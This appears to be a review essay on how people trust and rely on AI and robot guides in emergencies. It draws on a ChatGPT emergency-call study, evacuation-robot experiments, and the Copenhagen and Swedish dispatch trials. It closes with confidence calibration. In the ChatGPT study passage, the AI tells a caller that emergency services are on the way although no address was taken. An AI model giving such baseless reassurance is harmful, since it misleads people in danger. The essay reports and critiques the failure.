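That answer could mean that the victim was unconscious but still breathing, or that he was not breathing at all and might need resuscitation within minutes. A good teammate would have stopped and asked only whether he was breathing. Instead, the AI told her to stay calm and press on the wound with a clean cloth, then asked where the wound was. Pressing on a heavily bleeding wound may well have been the right first step, but the AI never went back to check whether he was breathing.

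The AI then asked whether the bleeding was slowing down, and she said it wasn't. This was another good moment to stop and ask a question, such as whether she was pressing with both hands or whether blood had soaked through the cloth. Instead, the AI told her to keep pressing firmly and asked if she could raise the injured shoulder above the heart. She said no. It asked about signs of shock, such as pale or clammy skin, and she said there were some.

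The AI then told her to keep the victim warm and keep monitoring his breathing, and said that emergency services were on the way. Nobody had asked for an address, so the AI had no basis for saying that help was coming. The instruction to monitor his breathing also made no sense, because she had said he might not be breathing. She had enough information to notice both problems, but she turned to the mannequin and said, "You're good."

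In its last turn, the AI thanked the caller, told her to stay on the line until help arrived and to call back if anything changed, and said goodbye. She could not both stay on the line and call back, and when she last mentioned the bleeding, she said it had not slowed.

In the exit interview she said the AI had been helpful and had given good advice, but that she would have liked "more guidance rather than just telling me what to do". She did not express this reservation during the call, but her silence is hard to interpret. A mannequin does not breathe and is unlikely to have had clammy skin, so she was probably making up some of her answers to keep the exercise going. She may also have let an odd remark pass because she took it for part of the exercise.

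### Did the callers trust blindly?

The study found some signs of blind trust. The AI told about half of the participants to reposition the victim and a fifth to use or look for a tourniquet. Grace and colleagues note that such steps are unsuitable for many bleeding injuries and can cause harm. A tourniquet goes around an arm or leg, so it is of little use on a shoulder wound. Yet participants generally described the AI's instructions as accurate and easy to follow. A man who scored 1 for first aid said his AI teammate had impressed him and that he "trusted it right away".

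The poor scores are weak evidence of blind trust, because most of the people who failed had received good instructions. Of the 20 who failed, one did not hear the instruction to use a cloth, one the instruction to apply pressure, and six the instruction to maintain it. Even if these were eight different people, the other 12 heard all three instructions and still left out at least one action. They may have followed the AI too little. A novice who hears "apply firm pressure" can press far too lightly and think she has complied, and an AI on a voice line cannot see her hands.

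Bad advice may have contributed in other ways. A participant might have let go of the wound to move the body, or stopped pressing when the AI started talking about warmth and reassurance. The paper does not report which action each person missed, so we can't tell how often either happened.

The two groups' equal trust in the AI is also less surprising than it first seems. Both groups received mostly the same instructions, and the researchers do not report telling anyone their score before the questionnaire. If the AI performed about equally well for both groups, even people with perfectly calibrated trust would have rated it similarly.

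Some evidence suggests that trust did respond to events. Participants whose sessions had more turns trusted the AI less (r = −0.517), perhaps because longer conversations gave them more opportunities to notice problems, or because sceptical people talk more. The woman who scored 5 gave an account consistent with trust based on evidence, saying she had found it difficult to trust an AI at first and "started trusting it when it did provide accurate information".

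The design of the study may explain much of the passivity. The prompt told the AI to ask a question every time it spoke, so the obvious response for a caller was to answer. In sessions where the AI asked questions more often, participants asked fewer of their own (r = −0.415). Grace and colleagues also classified turns by their grammar, so an objection such as "I can't lift him" would count as a statement. Participants gave no commands, but some may still have resisted the AI in other ways.

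The study's main limitation is that no participants spoke to a human call taker. People who phone 9-1-1 may rarely give orders to human call takers either, so the study cannot show that callers defer to an AI in particular. The researchers had also told participants to work with ChatGPT, which gave them a reason to cooperate that a real caller would not have. Participants also had less reason to object, because nobody was actually hurt.

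The sample is small, and the successful group has so few people that one person changes its percentages by 20 points. Grace and colleagues note that participants' informal knowledge of first aid may have affected both their conversations and their scores.

The paper also contains errors. It reports that 75% of the successful group were women, which is impossible in a group of five; the participant list shows four women, or 80%. It gives the same correlation (r = 0.516, p = 0.010) between AI commands and better first aid as between AI commands and AI statements, and another pair of results shares the value 0.426. These could be coincidences, but copying mistakes seem more likely. The published p-values also fit 24 sessions better than 25, so the analysis may have left one out. The main trust averages match the individual scores.

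The researchers used ChatGPT in early 2024, with only a short prompt and a voice plug-in. It was far weaker than the models of late 2026, and a newer model might well have asked again about the victim's breathing. The study provides evidence of how people behaved when an AI made mistakes, but it cannot show how often a current AI call taker would make them. Callers were passive, and participant 15 did not question some remarks that she could have. Blind trust is one plausible reason, but the study did not establish it.

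### People who followed a faulty robot

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes an experiment in which people also followed a poor guide, in this case a fire evacuation robot. Participants first saw how the robot behaved in an ordinary task, then had to decide whether to follow it in what appeared to be an emergency, with artificial smoke and fire alarms.

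Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know what the study was about. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. The volunteer then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in.

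The main experiment had 26 participants, all of whom followed the robot. Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the robot had earlier taken 13 of them straight to the room and the other 13 by a roundabout route.

To find out what would make people stop following the robot, the researchers ran small additional groups in which it broke down before the emergency, stood still or gave obviously wrong directions. Some people followed its directions even when it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. But participants started to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 participants left through the marked exit.

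Following the robot was more reasonable than it sounds. Smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, so participants had good reason to try another way out. According to Wagner's slides, few of them noticed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot, which makes their obedience weaker evidence of blind trust. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged and followed the robot because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

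In a later physical experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a smoke alarm went off without warning while people were taking part in another activity with a robot. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, who were in various conditions, followed it. But the published summary does not mention any earlier mistakes by the robot, so the study does not replicate the Georgia Tech experiment's most surprising result, that people kept following a robot after seeing it fail.

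In online simulations, by contrast, many participants abandoned a robot after one failure, especially if they had somewhere else to go. These experiments help separate the possible reasons callers defer to an AI call taker.

### An AI in the leader's role

The prompt in the ChatGPT study made the AI the leader, so the AI asked the questions and gave the instructions in a setting where the public already expects a competent authority to tell them what to do. Grace and colleagues think this role encouraged participants to defer, and they propose letting the caller and the AI change roles during a call. However, their study had no condition in which the AI acted as an adviser, so it cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the advice. The Georgia Tech researchers similarly suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" for people under time pressure, but they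 did not test this separately.

A training game for mass-casualty emergencies gives some direct evidence that a robot's assigned role affects how people respond to it. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes how participants examined virtual patients and decided who needed treatment first, while a robot gave them subtle hints. The researchers told one group that a human was operating the robot remotely, another that it was an AI working with them, and a third that it was an AI competing against them. The third group paid less attention to the robot's messages than the other two did.

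A few words about what a robot is for can change how much people listen to it, but they don't necessarily make people trust it more. People who believed a human was in control learned the most, while those who thought of the robot as an AI collaborator were more inclined to blame it for failures. The university's article gives no figures, and none of the groups had the robot as a leader.

A plausible role can make people obey even when they have serious doubts. Wagner's slides describe an experiment by Booth and others in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students later said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Those 13 relied on the robot without trusting it, though not in an emergency.

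### Time pressure

It is unclear from the evidence whether people in a hurry obey instructions more because they have less time to question them. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. Some robots went straight to the exit, some wandered before finding it and some stopped in the wrong place. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but the participants did not know that it would.

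In the first experiment, participants earned a $1 bonus for getting out of the maze quickly. The bonus started to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. The second experiment presented the maze as a building in an unspecified emergency, and participants would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. For each experiment, the researchers analysed people who had chosen the robot in the first round.

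| | Kept the robot after it had done well | Kept the robot after it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In the simulated emergency, nearly half of the participants abandoned the robot after it performed badly. This counts against the idea that urgency makes people obey without thinking, since they should then have been more forgiving. Their stated trust also matched their choices more closely than in the money version, where about half of those who kept the failed robot did not say they trusted it, and several said they kept it out of curiosity. About 70% of people took the robot in the first place when survival was at stake, compared with 85% when only money was.

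This comparison shows that the idea of an emergency does not by itself make people follow a guide that has failed them. It cannot settle the effect of time pressure, because both versions had a time limit and differed mainly in the stakes, though the robots also looked different.

Everyone in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed the robot through the smoke. This may be because the alarm was already sounding, the robot was in front of them, and nobody asked whether they wanted a guide, whereas people on a computer chose calmly from a menu before the clock started. Wagner suggests that virtual tests may miss how visceral such situations are. The physical experiment is better evidence of how a 9-1-1 caller would behave, since she does not choose who answers and the emergency has already begun, although the experiment was small and its participants had doubts about its realism.

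Grace and colleagues gave all their participants the same urgent task, so they did not measure how time pressure affects reliance on a language model. They found no significant link between how long people took and how much they trusted the AI. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give people the same AI and the same errors with different amounts of time.

### Lack of knowledge

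A caller may follow a doubtful instruction because she has no better idea of what to do. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran an online experiment that shows how much having an alternative matters. They placed 480 people in a virtual office, where a robot first guided them to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot made an obvious mistake on the way, going in a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to find an exit, with none visible from where they were. For some, the robot offered to lead the way to the right, and in half of those cases a crowd of virtual people ran to the left.

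| Followed a robot that led the way | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

With nothing else to go on, most participants followed even a robot that had already made a mistake, but hardly any did when a crowd offered another option. The earlier mistake reduced following by 15 percentage points without the crowd and by 33 with it. The researchers ran the two versions separately and compared them only descriptively, so the exact difference is uncertain. The pattern is plausible, though, because people who doubt a guide can act on their doubt more easily if they have an alternative.

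The crowd was not necessarily right, since both exits were the same distance away. Having an alternative can make people less dependent on a guide without making them better at judging the guide.

How the robot gave directions also mattered. In other conditions, stationary robots pointed people from one robot to the next, and only 27% followed them, even without a crowd or an earlier mistake. An AI call taker that stays on the line and gives one step at a time is arguably more like the robot that leads the way, though no experiment has compared the two.

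Most callers have no crowd to follow. A person alone with someone who is bleeding can do what the AI says, guess or do nothing, and following an imperfect AI may well be the best of these. Several people in the 2017 maze experiments kept a robot that had failed because, they wrote, it was still better than searching alone. In the ChatGPT study, participant 24 said that "having nothing beside [me] in dangerous situations is worse". She gave the AI full marks for trust and scored 1 for first aid. If she meant that any help is better than none, her reliance was reasonable even if she trusted the AI too much.

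A little knowledge does not always help callers. Participant 21 said he trusted the AI after its first few answers because it had confirmed what he already suspected was correct. He also scored 1. Agreeing with the AI made him more confident, but either he and the AI were both wrong about something or he didn't do what he thought he was doing.

### Fluent and confident speech

Language models speak fluently whether or not they are right. A caller with no medical knowledge can't easily tell whether an instruction is correct, so she may judge it by how it sounds. Participant 13 in the ChatGPT study scored 2, yet she found the AI "calm and reassuring" and felt confident that things would be fine if she followed its instructions.

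Robot experiments show that explanations can make people more likely to follow a guide even when its directions are no better. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) studied a virtual robot whose directions differed from the movement of a crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

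Apologies and promises can have a similar effect. Wagner's slides describe online experiments in which a robot took a roundabout route, then tried to win back trust by apologising for taking so long, promising to be a better guide next time or claiming to have repaired its camera. In Wagner's chart, trust was about 23% when the message came soon after the mistake and about 70% when it came as the person was deciding where to go, although the robot was equally reliable in both cases.

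An AI call taker has this advantage throughout a call because it speaks just when the caller has to act. If it apologises for mishearing an address and promises to be more careful, the caller may feel reassured, although the apology is no evidence that it will hear the next address correctly.

These experiments tested what a robot said, not how smoothly or confidently it spoke. Testing the effect of fluency would require giving people identical instructions in a confident voice and in a hesitant one. Grace and colleagues could not make this comparison because they used the same prompt and plug-in for everyone. They did find no significant relationship between trust and differences in the AI's mix of commands, questions and statements. Callers may therefore respond to a general impression of competence and hardly notice the details of style.

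### Absence of feedback

An error can affect a person's trust only if they recognise it as an error. While preparing the 2017 experiments, Robinette and colleagues tried several ways for a robot to fail and had to discard most of them because people did not realise that anything was wrong. One robot searched every part of the maze except the place where the exit was, then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants did not understand that it was stuck.

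The researchers kept only the failures that were easier to spot. Even so, at least eight of the 120 people guided by a failing robot in the first round did not realise that it had performed badly, because they had no standard to judge it by.

First aid poses the same problem. Participants 8 and 9 in the ChatGPT study both said that the AI's advice had worked, but both scored 2. A person with no training can see blood but may not know how quickly it should stop, and the AI never told the two participants that they were doing something wrong. Grace and colleagues therefore propose giving people live feedback on their performance. Robinette's team drew a stricter lesson from the staged fire, that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly at all times or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers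 more than humans?*

Feedback is not enough if the AI does not act on it. Participant 15 noticed that the bleeding was not slowing and reported it when the AI asked, but the AI just told her to continue. Her case looks more like a failure of communication than blind trust.

### When the message does not get through

An Oxford study suggests that failed communication can do a great deal of damage even when people do not defer to an AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or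 to a control group, which could use any method they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people who used the models at choosing an action, and significantly better at naming a condition.

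Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the person mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

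The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. So users often received a correct suggestion and did not use it. This is partly because the models suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and left the user to choose. The conditions users listed were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions overall, so users had little ability to pick out the correct ones.

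This is almost the reverse of blind trust. Someone who accepted all of the model's suggestions would have listed the right condition more often, along with several wrong ones. There was some undue deference, and one user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another user withheld information to test the model, and some steered the conversation away from its mistakes.

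The same explanation fits parts of the ChatGPT study. Participant 9 said he had not been able to explain the situation exactly, and the AI never clarified what participant 15 meant by an ambiguous "No". At least 12 people heard the AI's essential instructions but did not carry them out well enough. If communication is the main problem, making callers more sceptical will not help them much. The AI would need to ask clearer questions and find out what the caller is doing.

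The two studies cannot be compared directly. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios, and they acknowledge that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of a life-threatening situation. Their models, from 2024, are also old. Their participants decided what to ask, how long to continue and which suggestion to accept, whereas the AI call taker asked the questions and told people what to do next. This difference in control may explain why the Oxford participants neglected so much correct advice while the callers seemed so compliant, but testing that would require an experiment that gives the same AI both roles.

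## Why professionals disregard AI alerts that are right

The Oxford participants who did not use correct advice were members of the public, but trained call takers can also fail to use correct guidance. The best evidence comes from real emergency calls in Copenhagen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of software that warned call takers when a patient might be in cardiac arrest. The software detected more arrests than the call takers did, but the call takers recognised about as many with its alerts as without them.

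Distrust of the alerts is only one of several possible reasons for the result, because more than four in five alerts were false and the call takers recognised most of the arrests without help. The researchers concluded that the call takers had not complied with the alerts, which is probably true of some calls.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. About 70% of its call takers, whom the paper calls medical dispatchers, are nurses, and the rest are paramedics. They all receive six weeks of training in communication, setting priorities and giving CPR instructions.

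Hildt (2025) explains in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the software transcribed the call, and a classifier then judged whether it was about a cardiac arrest. The classifier recalculated the probability every second, using everything the caller and call taker had said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, an alert could appear conspicuously on the call taker's main screen. The alert gave no reasons and did not interrupt her other work. She could ignore it, but if she heeded it, her instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

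Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised eligible calls that crossed the threshold, rather than call takers. In one group, the alert appeared on the screen. In the other, the software recorded the time of the alert but kept it hidden. The same person could therefore see an alert on one suspicious call and nothing on the next. A call taker could infer little from the absence of an alert, because the servers were too small for the workload and the software missed about a quarter of all calls.

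The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 as suspected arrests. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these, then excluded 4,588, nearly all because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no record of an arrest. They also removed repeat calls about the same incident, calls forwarded from other services, arrests that ambulance crews had witnessed, and calls in which someone had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with the alert shown and 336 with it hidden.

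Call takers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests with alerts (93.1%) and 304 of the 336 without (90.5%). This difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Call takers started CPR instructions in 64.8% of the calls with alerts and 61.9% of those without, also not a significant difference.

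Starting CPR instructions was also a weak point. In the group with alerts, call takers recognised 296 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 206 calls. That gap of 90 calls is about four times the number of arrests they missed, and an alert that only helps with recognition cannot close it.

Across all the calls it processed, the software flagged 85.0% of the arrests, while the call takers recognised 77.5% but raised far fewer false alarms. The claim that the software outperformed them is based on the recognition rates.

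### Why ignoring an alert can be reasonable

Cardiac arrest is rare even on an emergency line. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls, or one in 152, were about an arrest that the registry confirmed and no ambulance crew had witnessed. The software's specificity, the share of calls without an arrest that it correctly did not flag, was 97.4%. Even so, the other 2.6% amounted to thousands of false alerts.

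| | Arrest | No arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

These counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. They give the alert's precision, the share of alerts that are true:

precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 944 ÷ 5,310 ≈ 17.8%

About 18% of the alerts were true. They were still informative, since the probability of a cardiac arrest before an alert was under 1%. But when the call takers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

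The software dates from before 2019, and a newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but the base rate would be the same. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, only about 36% of alerts would be true. Specificity would have to reach about 99.4% for half of the alerts to be true.

An alert matters most when the call taker does not already suspect an arrest, and in those cases it was right much less than 18% of the time. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if call takers had heeded every alert in both groups. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 that they missed with the alert on the screen and 32 that they missed with it hidden. They would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 patients who were not in arrest and had received a lesser response. That is about 28 unnecessary full responses for each additional arrest recognised.

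Heeding every alert would have changed the call taker's decision in about 1,573 calls, and the alert was right in only 3.4% of these. Suppose a caller says her father is awake and complaining of chest pain, and an alert appears. A call taker who ignores alerts when she sees no sign of cardiac arrest will be right about 28 times out of 29. In the remaining case, ignoring the alert counts as under-reliance because the alert was right, even if she had good reason to doubt it.

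Whether 28 extra responses are too many depends partly on values. The extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Across the whole region, about three more ambulances would have been sent this way each day, and one more arrest would have been recognised every nine days. A health service might accept that trade-off. But Hildt points out that false alarms can take ambulances away from patients who urgently need them, and the trial did not test whether heeding the alerts would have saved lives.

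A call taker can't settle this trade-off during a call. She could also have asked again whether the patient was breathing normally, which would have taken fewer resources than sending a physician. With a 3% chance of cardiac arrest, it may be reasonable not to send the full response, but it is much harder to justify not asking one more question.

### Possible explanations for the result

Blomberg and colleagues measured how many cardiac arrests the call takers recognised, how quickly, and whether they gave CPR instructions. The researchers did not measure trust or report asking call takers why they acted as they did. They inferred a lack of compliance from the results and suggested that staff needed more training and more confidence in the software. Hildt notes that no empirical study had investigated the reasons, so any explanation must rely on indirect evidence.

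One explanation, which does not involve distrust, is that call takers had little room to improve, since those in the group without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. That is well above their 77.5% for all arrests, probably because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and these tended to be easier for people to recognise too. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, but an improvement of that size was impossible from 90.5%.

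The alerts also came late. They appeared about 1.4 minutes into the call on average, some 20 seconds before the call takers recognised the arrest. In the group whose alerts were hidden, the gap was 22 seconds, so seeing the alert made almost no difference to their speed. But 20 seconds is not long to notice a display, ask the caller another question and listen to the answer. A call taker who took an alert seriously and checked it could easily have recognised the arrest no sooner than a colleague who never saw one, and the trial's timings would make it look as if she had ignored it.

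Neither explanation accounts for the 22 arrests that call takers never recognised despite an alert. Low precision may explain some of these. Staff who often encounter false alarms may respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. In Copenhagen, the software showed 2,581 alerts over 16 months, or about five a day for the entire centre. An individual call taker may have gone several shifts without seeing one, so it is more plausible that she learned most alerts were wrong than that their number overwhelmed her.

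If so, her trust may have been fairly well calibrated, but she lacked a way to tell the true alerts from the false ones. Blomberg and colleagues did not report whether call takers responded less to alerts as the trial went on, which would have helped to test this explanation.

The software gave no reasons for its alerts, which could have made the problem worse. If it had highlighted the word "snoring", for example, the call taker could have asked the caller to describe the sound. Hildt considers it plausible that the missing explanations contributed to the call takers' hesitancy, and cites earlier work by Amann and others suggesting that explanations could increase both trust and compliance. But the experiments described earlier suggest that explanations may only make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

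Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in supporting emergency medical decisions* describes a hospital experiment in which Drexel University researchers gave 35 emergency care providers 12 scripted cases of injured children. The providers decided most accurately when they saw both information compiled by an AI and a treatment recommendation, which suggests that recommendations can add something to information. However, the experiment did not test a recommendation alone, which would have been the closest match to the Copenhagen alert, so it does not measure how much reasons would have added to a bare alert.

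The Copenhagen researchers emphasise insufficient training as an explanation, writing that, in hindsight, they should have given call takers more education to improve compliance. This might have helped, but training people simply to obey would also have led them to act on the false alerts. The researchers also mention that call takers may have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on calls without them, which would have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the alerts' benefit.

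People may also be wary of AI in general. *Let's Think Together!* describes a simulation called NeoCITIES, in which teams of three allocated scarce emergency resources. It reports that teams that included AI trusted their AI teammates less. But people's trust in a tool is a poor guide to whether they rely on it. Blomberg and colleagues cite a review of emergency departments in which clinicians considered decision support tools useful but seldom used them.

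The high starting point and the short lead time probably explain much of why the alerts made so little measurable difference. The frequent false alerts could reasonably explain why some true ones had no effect, but without interviews we cannot tell how many call takers rejected an alert and how many never registered it.

### A Swedish trial in which staff followed the software

A later trial shows that emergency staff do not always disregard AI. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested software in two Swedish regions between February 2021 and December 2024. They noted that recent systematic reviews had found only one earlier randomised trial in this field.

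The Swedish software instead helped ambulance dispatchers decide who should get a free ambulance when two or more patients with low-priority needs were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. It based the rating on the nurses' notes, their answers in the triage system, and details such as the patient's age. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose a different patient.

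The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later had the highest National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ties also counted as correct. They analysed 1,245 of these decisions.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions analysed | 585 | 660 |
| Chose the patient the software ranked highest | 54.0% | 80.9% |
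| Chose correctly | 62.5% | 68.3% |

Staff agreed with the software far more often when they could see its choice, so they were clearly responding to the recommendation. It is less certain that their decisions improved (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped short of their planned sample of 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also caution that changing only the random seed they used to fill in missing data could change whether the result is significant.

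If staff had always followed the software, they would have chosen correctly in 72.2% of cases, about 4 percentage points more than they did. For every 100 decisions, they overrode the software about 19 times, and the overrides that worsened the decision outnumbered those that improved it by about four. The colour that showed the software's confidence did not significantly affect how often staff followed the software.

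The researchers suspect that dispatchers sometimes repeated a comparison in the hope of seeing the software's recommendation. Staff ended 350 comparisons without sending an ambulance and then compared the same patient again. Of these 350, 200 had started in the group without the recommendation, more than chance would predict.

The Swedish and Copenhagen trials differed in several ways that could explain why staff behaved so differently, though no experiment has tested these factors separately. The Swedish recommendation was right most of the time, while most Copenhagen alerts were wrong. Following the Swedish recommendation did not require an extra ambulance, because the dispatcher had to send the available one to somebody anyway. The Swedish staff also had less reason to prefer their own judgement, since without the software they chose correctly in 62.5% of cases, compared with 55.7% expected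 from choosing at random. They asked for the recommendation when they needed it, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared while the call taker was questioning the caller.

It is also unclear how long this cooperation would last. Spangler and colleagues found no significant loss of compliance over time, but their best estimate was that the odds of compliance fell by 2% each month (p = 0.07). If that decline were real, the odds would have fallen by more than half over the nearly four years of the trial.

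Evidence from hospitals similarly suggests that professionals will use AI advice. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*, summarises an evaluation of an AI tool for nurses who decide how urgently arriving patients need care. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. But nurses can see their patients, unlike call takers.

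### Corrected errors and spoiled decisions

When paramedics phone a hospital about an injured child who is on the way, the hospital has to decide from their report how large a trauma team to assemble. *Trauma triage is challenging* (Goldbaum, 2026) describes a 2026 University at Buffalo study that used 133 paediatric cases to test whether a language model could help. The model shortened each transcript by about 80%, summarised the important facts and recommended a level of response.

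The model's accuracy was similar to that of the trauma staff. The staff made a decision and then saw the model's output. If their decision had been wrong, seeing the output tripled their odds of correcting it.

The practical effect of tripled odds depends on what share of their mistakes staff would otherwise have corrected, which Goldbaum's article does not report. Tripling the odds would raise a correction rate of 25% to 50%, or a rate of 50% to 75%.

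The study also does not report how often staff changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the model's output. Suppose staff are right in 80 of 100 cases and correct 10 of their 20 mistakes with the model's help. If they also abandon 10 of their 80 right decisions because of its output, they are still right in only 80 cases. The study reports something like relative AI reliance (switching to right advice), one of the two ratios introduced earlier, but judging whether reliance is appropriate also requires the other, relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice).

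Peter Kim, the study's corresponding author, told Goldbaum that clinicians make better decisions when they see a recommendation alongside their own thinking. That may be true, but the odds of correcting mistakes do not establish it on their own. In their more cautious published conclusion, Balaji, Fox and Seger describe a retrospective review and call for further validation of clinical outcomes, generalisability and user acceptance before widespread use.

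AI advice can spoil good decisions, at least among people in training. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomised trial in which some teams of students could consult a language model during simulated trauma cases. The teams with the model were no faster or more accurate overall, and they often deferred to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose the wrong answer, while the teams without it generally did better.

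### Why a general warning would do harm

Advice to be more sceptical of AI might suit those students, but it could have made the Swedish dispatchers' decisions worse because they already overrode the software too often. If they had ignored it completely, they would have chosen correctly in 62.5% of cases, like the group without recommendations, instead of 68.3%.

As the earlier example of 100 instructions showed, people who override an accurate AI at random reject far more right instructions than wrong ones. A remedy for blind trust must therefore make people more likely to doubt the wrong instructions without making them equally likely to doubt the right ones.

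This matters even more for callers than for professionals. A Copenhagen call taker who ignored an alert could still rely on her training and her own questions, which were enough to recognise most arrests. A caller with no first-aid training who rejects an AI's correct instruction to start chest compressions may have nothing else to rely on.

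## Telling people when to rely on the AI

Grace and colleagues proposed several cues that might help callers tell an AI's wrong instructions from its right ones, but did not test them. The AI could say how confident it is, ask the caller to check something specific, or give her live feedback on her first aid. Researchers have tested similar cues mostly on people answering questions on a screen, with both hands free and time to think. Someone kneeling beside a patient may respond differently.

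### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

To state its confidence, an AI needs an internal signal that tends to be higher when an instruction is right than when it is wrong. Developers can calculate one from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers, or they can ask the model how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after the model has answered. As the title indicates, that number is a better guide to how committed the model is to its answer than to whether the answer is right.

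A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Among all the instructions it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

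ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose an AI call taker gives 100 instructions at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Instructions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 points |

ECE = (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.20) = 0.11

The AI's confidence is 11 percentage points too high on average.

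Confidence scores with a perfect ECE can still be useless to a caller. This AI gets 74 of the 100 instructions right. If it stated 74% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but she couldn't use its confidence to decide which instructions to doubt. The overconfident version helps her more, because 20 of its 26 errors are among the 40 instructions it gave with lower confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues therefore also use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the overconfident AI in the example scores about 0.75, and the AI whose confidence is always 74% scores 0.5.

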